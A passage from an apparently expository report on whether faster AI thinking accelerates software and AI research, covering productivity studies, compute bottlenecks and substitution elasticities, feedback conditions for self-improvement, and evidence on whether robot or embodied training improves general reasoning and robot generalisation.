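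That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the tools' effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the usage levels of April 2026, but adoption wasn't randomized because developers chose when to start. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate the gain because it grows with use.

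The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company dealt with this mostly by handing reviews to software. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written human comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent.

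By these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39). If the company had kept the share with comments at 39 percent, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they did, total volume could also have grown only 1.7-fold. Letting that share fall doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality, since developers reversed about the same proportion of changes as before. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

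*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows code through to releases, the packaged versions that users can install. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the paper's estimates for developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

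| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. Anyone who had forecast releases from lines of code would have overestimated them thirteenfold, for much the same reason that token counts are misleading.

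The extra software also attracted little extra use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, for which finding users is less of a problem.

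Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a low elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They estimate 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage. A common formula for two inputs, each measured relative to its starting level, is

output = (p × AI input^k + (1 − p) × human input^k)^(1/k), where k = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity and p is the initial weight of the AI input. Enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other. At σ = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, and at σ = 0.25 the limit is tighter. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.5 and no extra human effort, an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise output at that stage by 26 percent, compared with 100 percent under Amdahl's law.

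### The slow company and the fast one

Forecasters who expect the most from speed are thinking mainly of AI research, where computing power may be the scarce input rather than reviewers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power, 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
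|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies | Among the best in the world |

AutomatedCorp has 50 years because its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people for one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The increase in speed from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and the increase in staff is larger, so he expects at least a tenfold acceleration, and his best guess is twentyfold.

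He challenges sceptics to explain why slower researchers would do so much harm if faster ones would do so little good. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. An ordinary human laboratory would look to them much like AutomatedCorp, and they could use the same argument about compute to predict that it would gain little from its speed. If that prediction would be wrong, sceptics need a reason to believe that extra speed stops helping at about the human level.

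The comparison changes speed, staff numbers and quality together, so it doesn't estimate the effect of speed alone. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three because AI systems don't sleep, which leaves about 17 for faster thinking and better coordination. The comparison also assumes AI researchers as good as the best people, and faster inference may not supply that ability.

Greenblatt concedes that gains and losses could differ for several reasons. People may lose more by having a week instead of a year than they would gain by having 50 years, because starting a project takes time. A company may also have already balanced its spending on staff and computing. He compares this to a wheat farm, which would grow far less with 100 times less water but would hardly benefit from 100 times more. He doubts that this matters much for AI, since the computing power used in research grew more than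 ten-million-fold in about 12 years without becoming useless for lack of researchers.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) replied that the scarce input might be experiments at nearly the scale of the largest models. Total computing power has grown enormously, but so have those models, so a company may not be able to run any more of these experiments than before. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on a model as small as GPT-2 (2019), because the method might show no sign of working on a model that weak.

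Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, trained with perhaps 1,000 times less computation. He equates that reduction with a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which AutomatedCorp would make in under three months at 20 times today's pace. This answer works only if the smaller models are still large enough to learn from.

Another commenter thought SlowCorp was a misleading comparison because it would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody has designed research methods for that ratio. The commenter argued that a company that had always had few, slow researchers would have automated more of its experiments and would lag much less, but couldn't estimate how much less. I think the SlowCorp argument exposes an assumption that sceptics have to defend, but its tenfold figure depends on a guess about SlowCorp.

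### Can thinking replace computing power?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. A company with faster thinkers can do without some chips if careful thought can replace experiments. Otherwise, research will stall once the chips are fully in use.

Their method relies on prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies that can easily swap one for the other should have responded by using far more computing per employee. The elasticity σ is the slope of that response:

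ln(computing power ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, which means that one input can easily substitute for the other. When they replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments. If the two inputs have equal weights and the other input is held fixed, ten times as much thinking raises research effort 4.6-fold at an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all at zero.

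The results conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Labour's share of spending shrank over the period, which means companies were replacing people with computing if the falling price is the relevant one. If the rising price is the relevant one, companies kept paying for experiments because they had no substitute.

The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing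 in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The elasticities would change if the ratio changed over the years, but not if it was constant at a different value.

Whitfill and Wu show that, with computing power fixed, a low elasticity would make runaway progress implausible, because such progress would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human staff would eventually cause an explosion. A large but limited acceleration would still be possible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about runaway progress, but it also lists limited computing power for experiments as a major obstacle, along with the months it can take to train each new model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves limits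 on experiments out of its model, so its results apply only if those limits don't constrain progress.

### How strong the feedback is

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three responses:

(algorithms to research effort) × (research effort to AI capability) × (AI capability to algorithms) > 1

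They set the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit had been near zero in early 2025, and Claude had gained 16 points on the index since then, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true gain is likely to be further below the threshold. They also expect the gain to rise as models improve, and they describe the calculation as very rough.

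The calculation concerns more capable models, not faster ones. It measures the AI workforce by computing power and capability, not serial speed, so a few fast researchers count the same as many slow ones. It also shows that thinking and experiments compete for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Computing power can also limit progress after researchers have found a better algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

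capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so neatly, but the paper cites evidence that improvements have helped large models more than small ones. If so, fast thinkers could invent methods that they don't yet have the chips to use.

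### Processes that keep their own time

A company that buys more chips also needs data centres built to house them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A faster model can draft a planning application sooner, but it can't shorten the public hearing or the time concrete takes to harden.

Biology has similar delays. If cells in a culture double once a day, a thousand cells take ten days to become a million, whether the scientist planned the experiment in an hour or a second. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years spent on planning and analysis and eight on laboratory work and trials. Instant thinking would save two years and make the project 1.25 times as fast.

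Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that much research needs equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. It attributes about 10 percent of productivity growth to private research and development and 50 percent to capital deepening (giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings). By those figures, even if research became very fast, much of economic growth would still depend on how quickly people can build things.

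### How faster thinkers could shrink the slow part

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a job stays the same, but faster thinkers may be able to shorten it. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and five experiments of one day each. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total from 10 days to 5.5, and under the law no increase in thinking speed could more than double the project's speed. But a fast team could instead do three times as much thinking in a day and a half, and choose its experiments so well that it needed only two. The project would then take 3.5 days, a speed-up of almost 2.9 times.

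Researchers have plenty of room to make better choices about which ideas to try. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, and contributors said most of their time went to ideas that failed.

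It is less clear whether AI can recognise those failures in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This gives some support to the reply to Amdahl, though Anthropic was testing its own model. In the NanoGPT study, six AI models with up to $10,000 to spend made only small contributions, starting from a version that was already well optimised.

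*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. A faster robot with the same reach would run out of apples it could pick sooner. For gains to continue, the model would also have to get better at finding difficult improvements.

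Simulation can replace some physical tests. An engineer can try thousands of wing shapes on a computer and build only the best few. This works where people understand the process well enough to simulate it, but less well for a new drug's side effects, which may depend on biology that nobody has described. Simulations also need chips, so some of the time saved in the laboratory is spent waiting for computation in the data centre.

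Fast planners can also run slow processes in parallel. If each test of a cell culture takes ten days, testing 100 cultures in sequence takes 1,000 days, but testing them all at once takes ten, provided the laboratory has the equipment and no test depends on an earlier result. Choosing better candidates to test also helps, even when the tests take just as long. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds in trials and better analysis raises that to one in five, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs.

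Organisations can move slow work from people to software, as the company that He and colleagues studied did with most of its code review. OpenAI has gone less far in its own use of Ultrafast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* reports that the model reads logs, suggests checks and helps prepare fixes when something breaks, while engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment. Those human decisions will take up a growing share of the time as the rest gets faster, and OpenAI can shorten them only by delegating more to the model.

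### What would show that it is happening

In software, the increase in releases should start to catch up with the increase in commits, without more outages or security faults. So far the gap has widened. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases to users by 10 percent, a little over a quarter as much. All the tools together raised commits by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, a sixth as much. The newest agents may not have had time to affect releases, so later data could differ.

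For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, and they suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost. A randomized trial comparing fast and standard inference would isolate the effect of speed if every team had the same total number of tokens. If thinking can replace computing power, the faster teams should get more improvements from each experiment. If they only use up their computing budget sooner and then wait, computing power is what limits their progress.

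Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a survey, which would be much cheaper than an experiment. Research managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the two inputs are complements. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than experimental results, but companies could collect them within days.

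In medicine, the signs would be a higher success rate in trials and fewer rounds of laboratory work for each successful drug. A rise in the number of proposed drugs would be much weaker evidence, because faster models can propose more candidates without choosing better ones.

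## Whether physical experience improves general reasoning

A robot could run some of the slow experiments that hold back a fast model, but that would only give the model access to the physical world. The larger hope is that acting in the world would make a model reason better about everything, including tasks that don't involve a robot. An experiment could test whether physical experience transfers in this way.

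### An experiment with matched models

Researchers would train three copies of one model for the same number of steps by the same method. The first would control robots and learn from the results. The second would study the first one's recordings without choosing any actions, like the kitten that rode in the carousel. The third would get more text. All three would then take tests that don't involve robots, such as mathematics, programming and law. If the first copy beat the second, acting would matter. If those two tied and both beat the third, physical data would matter, but watching would be enough.

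Each copy would need several training runs, because two runs with the same setup can differ by chance. Ideally, the physical data would also be included in the model's original training, since later training on any narrow material can make a model lose abilities it already had. Existing studies do parts of this, but many of them test whether text and images help robots, rather than whether physical experience improves general reasoning.

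### What web data gives robots

Training on text and images clearly helps robots. *PaLM-E* (2023) describes an early example, a Google language model that took in camera images and words and wrote plans for robots, while separate programs carried out the steps. It was tested on two tasks that involved grasping and stacking objects, with only 320 training examples for each. A version trained only on data from the robot being tested planned correctly about 31 and 33 percent of the time. A version also trained on data from other robots and a great deal of web data reached 74 and 75 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the web data from that of the other robots' data, but data from all the robots made up only 8.9 percent of the training mixture.

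Later models produce the movements themselves. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) refined the training method behind π0.5, a model from their company, Physical Intelligence. They had a mobile robot move objects it had never seen in training from a kitchen counter into a drawer. The robot followed its instructions more often if its model had also trained on ordinary web images with captions and questions. Leaving out that data made performance only slightly worse when the task was clearing a table. The web data seems to help most when a robot has to recognise an unfamiliar object named in its instructions.

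*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot model access to a second copy of the vision-language model it was built from, with the copy's weights frozen during robot training. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55 to about 65 percent. A single model twice the size reached only 56 percent, so the extra weights probably don't explain the gain.

Some general-purpose models can now control robots without becoming VLAs. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 456 difficult tasks with simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 percent using only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, with no chance to start again. The test excluded tasks that a smaller OpenAI model could solve, so the figure would be higher on a more ordinary set.

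They also ran 391 of the tasks with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts. Astra solved 77 percent of these, compared with 30 percent of the same tasks under the stricter rules. Restarts helped it more than knowing exactly where every object was. Astra could therefore work out how to do many physical tasks with practice, but often couldn't do them on the first try.

### What robot training takes away

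Transfer from robots to language has worked much less well. The smallest PaLM-E model, with 12 billion weights, lost 87.3 percent of its original performance on text-generation tests, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost 3.9 percent. Larger models evidently have more capacity to learn new tasks without losing old abilities. But robot data was a small part of the training mixture, so most of the loss may have come from training on images.

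The largest PaLM-E also set a record on a test that requires outside knowledge to answer questions about images. That result can't be attributed to the robot data either, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same mixture without that data.

Recent studies come closer to isolating the effect of robot data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion weights, with two robot models built from it. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL before and after robot training. *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026) covers models that learned to drive. In all three studies, the models trained on robot or driving data lost most of their ability to answer questions about images.

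| Source | Further training | Question test | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aissi and colleagues | Robot data (π0-FAST) | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 9.9 |
| Aissi and colleagues | Robot and web data (π0.5) | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | Robot data | POPE | 88.87 | 0.04 |
| *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer* | One set of driving data | nuScenes-QA | 29.2 | 11.1 |
| *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer* | Two sets of driving data | nuScenes-QA | 29.2 | 7.0 |

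POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. The robot-trained model scored 0.04 percent, probably because it had stopped giving usable answers. It may still have recognised the objects.

Robot training didn't even help the models answer questions about robots' surroundings. On a test set of such scenes, PaliGemma correctly answered 44 percent of questions about the state of objects and 22 percent of those about spatial relations. π0.5, which was trained on robot data, correctly answered 9 percent and zero percent.

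The knowledge a model keeps after training on robot data seems to depend on what that data contains. According to *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), the robot model OpenVLA got worse at nearly every kind of visual knowledge tested, with the largest losses on symbols such as traffic signs and arrows. It kept its knowledge of colour, which robots often need to find the right object.

Forgetting also happens outside robotics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 models that had further training in mathematics. Those that learned by imitating worked examples often got worse at other tasks. Those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, carried their gains over to other tasks much better. Most robot models learn by imitating demonstrations, so the training method may cause more of the forgetting than the physical content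 does.

### Protecting what the model already knows

Engineers have several ways to limit the loss, including one that Driess and colleagues call knowledge insulation. Their robot model has a large part that starts as an ordinary vision-language model and a small part, the action expert, that turns the large part's output into smooth movements. The action expert starts with random weights. In ordinary training, corrections for its errors pass back through the whole model, and the early ones disturb weights that already encode useful knowledge.

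Insulation stops those corrections from reaching the large part, so training the action expert doesn't change the large part's weights. The action expert can still use the large part's internal activity as input. The large part learns about robots separately, by predicting movements written as tokens, in training that also includes ordinary questions about images. When the robot runs, only the action expert produces the movements.

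This worked better than freezing the large part, which gave a success rate of zero on some tasks. That failure is good evidence that web images and text leave out something a robot needs. Insulation also made the robot follow instructions better. When told to put a spoon in a bin, a model without insulation picked up a piece of rubbish instead. But Driess and colleagues mainly tested robot tasks, so their results don't show how well an insulated model still reasons in words.

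Mixing in ordinary data doesn't reliably protect that ability. Yu and colleagues used equal amounts of robot data and image questions, and the model's general scores still fell steeply. The π0.5 model in the table had also trained on both kinds of data. But in the driving study, adding questions about traffic scenes raised the score on such questions to 60.2 percent and slightly improved the predicted driving paths. The higher question score is less impressive because the training questions had the same format as the test.

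*Actions as Language* (2025) describes a training method that expresses the robot's actions in ordinary language. The model already handles ordinary language well, so training has to change its weights very little. In more than 800 trials with real robots, the model could follow instructions in several languages, and it could still answer questions about images after training.

Aissi and colleagues restore abilities that a model lost during robot training. They subtract the original weights from the robot model's weights, split the result into many components, and learn how much of each to keep. The merged model scored 48.7 percent on VQAv2 and succeeded in 88 to 93 percent of simulated robot tasks, about as often as π0.5 itself. One set of weights can therefore support both visual question answering and robot control. But the merged model still scored below PaliGemma's 53.8 percent on VQAv2,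 so merging recovered old knowledge, with no sign that robot experience added to it.

### Results that point the other way

A few studies report no loss of general ability, or even gains. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about physical scenes. It did almost as well as before on seven general vision tests and improved on two of them, MMMU and ScienceQA, which ask academic questions about images. *EmbodiedBrain* (2025) reports that training in planning for robots preserved the original model's general abilities. These models mostly practised answering questions and writing plans, which is closer to their original training than producing motor commands.

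*RoboAlign* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on robot data raised scores on general image questions as well as spatial ones. This is some of the best evidence for useful transfer from robots. However, all the training methods it compared used the same robot images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the images from that of reinforcement learning. The general test also consisted of questions about pictures, which are very different from problems in law or programming.

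The closest thing to the matched experiment uses games instead of robots. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, using the same reinforcement learning recipe. In the games, the model saw a grid of text symbols, chose an action and saw the result. All the copies then answered 3,100 new problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with definite answers.

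| Further training | Reasoning Gym accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04 |
| Programming | 58.98 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 |
| Games | 63.48 |

The games helped with problems that the model had to answer without taking actions. Their lead over mathematics was 1.19 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs. Reasoning Gym also includes games. The results on competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

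*Play to Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on simple games such as Snake improved mathematical reasoning. Different games helped with different topics. Practice at rotating objects, for example, improved answers about angles and lengths. Choosing actions and seeing their results may therefore be good training for reasoning. But none of these games involved a body, so the results can't show that physical interaction is better than simulated interaction.

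### Pictures and the meanings of words

Smaller experiments have tested whether images help a model learn what words mean. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) compares models trained on text alone with models also trained on images. When text was scarce, the images helped the models learn some aspects of word meaning more efficiently. With a reasonably large amount of text, the text-only models did as well or sometimes better. Even with little text, the images helped most when the models learned little from how words occur together, because the models had trouble combining that information with the images.

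*Language with Vision* (2022) also found significant gains from images after training on two small collections of text. It used an older kind of model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and it measured how well the results matched people's ratings of word similarity. The gains held up across different amounts of text, so the two studies' results conflict on whether the advantage disappears.

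The 2023 result applies better to current language models because they are closer to the models tested. If it holds for them, pictures might greatly help a child who has heard a few million words but add little to the word knowledge of a model that has read trillions. An image can still contain facts that no text records. These experiments gave the models pictures, not bodies, so they can't show what a model would learn about "heavy" by lifting things.

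### What people blind from birth know

Studies of blind people test how much language can convey about things a learner has never perceived. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked sighted people and people blind from birth to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed about everything except colour.

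Blind people seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was, rather than mainly by remembering descriptions. If they had mainly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But they understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. From language, they had gained a better understanding of how colour works than of what colour particular objects are.

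These results show that someone can reason well about a property without having sensed it. They are much weaker evidence about language models. Blind people have touch, movement and human brains, which language models lack, although the models are trained on far more descriptions than any person hears.

### How far models without bodies have come

The record of such models is more direct evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments that they have to learn by acting in them. People can solve all of these environments. The best model scored about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the test in the same way.

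Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions, but the lower score is fairer for comparing it with other models. Either way, a system with no body can learn how an unfamiliar environment works by trying things in it, which is much of what advocates of embodiment thought language models lacked. However, the environments are software, and success in them doesn't mean that Astra could learn a physical skill such as tying a knot.

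Advocates of embodiment, including defenders of Brooks, can answer that Astra learned from text written by people with bodies. Text still can't convey some physical skills, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test them.

They can also answer that interaction in software may substitute for a body. Paolo and colleagues define embodiment broadly enough to allow for this, and they expect that a personal assistant that kept learning from its user could become an embodied agent "within a symbolic realm". Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result and the gains from training on games both fit this view, but they are evidence for learning through action rather than for robots.

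### Which claim about bodies this affects

Robot bodies do seem to supply data about movement that text lacks, since frozen models failed at robot tasks and Astra did far better when it could practise. There is little evidence so far that they supply data that improves general reasoning. Training models to imitate robot demonstrations has usually made them worse at other tasks, and the best methods mostly preserve what the models already knew. Reinforcement learning on robot data may do better, but nobody has shown that it improves reasoning more than the same training on games or mathematics.

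The claim that general intelligence requires a body is harder to test, because every model has learned from people who had one. Still, Astra's results make that claim difficult to defend for reasoning and for learning new software environments. They barely affect the separate claim that a body gives an existing intelligence access to physical work.

These conclusions come mostly from small models and limited robot data. Larger versions of PaLM-E lost much less of their language ability in training than smaller ones did. A model trained on far more varied physical experience might start to gain from it.

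## Whether more robots and more driving produce general skill

Robotics companies expect deploying more robots to give them far more, and more varied, physical training data. Some say they have found a scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more data. Developers have used such laws for years to guide the growth of language models. If one holds for robots too, a company might be able to give them general physical skill by collecting more hours of work.

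### What a robot scaling law predicts

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company post from November 2025, explains how one such law was measured. Generalist trained copies of a model on different amounts of general data about handling objects. Each copy then got the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. Finally, the copies had to predict the next movement in examples held back from training, and Generalist measured how far the predictions were from the real movements. The error followed a power law:

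L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the number of movement sequences in the general training data, and D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits to each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21 percent, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much.

A lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into more finished tasks. In a recording, every prediction starts from the right position, but a real robot has to continue from wherever its last movement left it. Suppose a task takes 100 movements and each has an independent 1 percent chance of ruining it. The robot will finish about 37 percent of the time. If the chance drops to 0.1 percent, it will finish about 90 percent of the time. Success can therefore rise suddenly while the error falls slowly. It can also hardly rise at all if the robot keeps failing at one difficult movement.

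Several different movements can also work. A hand can reach around a cup on the left or the right, and a model that averages the two will knock the cup over. Generalist therefore uses a second measure, which penalises a model for movements unlike those in the data. When Generalist combined two kinds of data from one supplier, the model's prediction error was worse than with either kind alone, but its score on the second measure was better.

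Generalist also tested real robots in blind comparisons, and models with more general training succeeded more often. The best ones, which also had over 550 hours of data on the specific tasks, reached a 99 percent success rate on some of those tasks. These are the company's own results, and the robots had trained on the tasks they were tested on. The law is therefore better evidence about how easily a robot can learn a chosen job than about how well it would do an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar home.

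### From an hour of practice to a single example

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, and gave success rates for three tasks on which it had tested both models. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No general training (%) | GEN-0 (%) | GEN-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
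| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that general training helps, because the first column shows the GEN-0 design without that training. The gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist added more data, changed the algorithms and introduced trial-and-error learning. Generalist also chose which tasks to show, and says that not every task it tried reached 99 percent.

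GEN-1's general training used no data from robots. The data came from people who wore cheap recording devices while they worked, and it had grown from 270,000 hours to half a million in five months. Some of the strongest evidence for scaling in robotics therefore concerns learning from human movement, and it doesn't show that deploying more robots would work as well.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports a result closer to general skill. The model was given one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and then tried the task with its weights unchanged. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59 percent of the time. Ten small updates to the weights, based on five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised this to 83 percent.

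In another test, Generalist trained the model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush and then gave it a dustpan. The model scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which no demonstration had shown. Generalist searched 1.9 million training scenes for similar activities and found nothing close. Independent replication on longer tasks would be strong evidence of transfer.

### New homes and new tasks

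Physical Intelligence has tested how success in unseen homes changes with the number of homes in the training data. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that the company's π0.5 model, trained on data from around 104 homes, did almost as well in new homes as a version trained in the test homes. This is again a company's own result, but it suggests that a robot may need to see only about a hundred homes before an unfamiliar room stops being a serious problem.

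The robot still often failed on its first try. The version trained in the test homes did little better, so most of those failures probably had causes other than unfamiliar homes. Rivière and Denain point out that a new kitchen may be easier to handle than dried food on a plate or a nearly full dishwasher.

Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) studied variety in a more controlled way in *RoboCasa365*, which introduces 365 household tasks in simulated kitchens. They gave copies of GR00T N1.5, a public robot model, different general training, then trained each copy on 50 target tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task. Sixteen of the target tasks were absent from the general training and required the robot to combine several skills.

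| General training | Success on all 50 tasks (%) | Success on the 16 new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 11.2 |
| Human demonstrations of 50 tasks | 34.7 | 23.8 |
| Human demonstrations of 300 tasks | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| The same 300 tasks plus synthetic data | 35.9 | 22.7 |

Training on more kinds of task helped most with new tasks. The synthetic data came from software that turned each human demonstration of a simple task into about a hundred variations. Adding 1,615 hours of this data to roughly 400 hours of human data lowered the scores, although a forecast based on total hours would have predicted a rise. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the added data.

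General training also wasn't enough by itself. Before GR00T learned from the target demonstrations, it succeeded at 42 percent of single-skill tasks in unfamiliar kitchens but at almost none of the tasks that combined skills.

A robot that learns on the job can also forget its earlier skills. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a model in four phases, each with longer tasks than the last. Its success rate on the simple first-phase tasks fell from 41.5 to 10.6 percent by the end. Companies can reduce such losses by continuing to train on old tasks, but they must keep the old data and pay for the extra training.

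Variety in robot bodies may help too. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one control model on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. It could then control real robots that it hadn't trained on.

### Broad tests of public models

Wen and colleagues excluded two broad tests from their latency study because public models did so badly on them even in static scenes. They cite average success rates for π0.5 of 16.9 percent on RoboCasa365 and 28.0 percent on RoboLab, which are very different tests.

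For RoboCasa365, Nasiriany and colleagues trained the public version of π0.5 on 30,000 human demonstrations in the simulator. The model that scored 16.9 percent had therefore practised most of the tested tasks. It succeeded at 39.6 percent of the single-skill tasks and 7.1 percent of the familiar combinations, but only 1.2 percent of the new ones.

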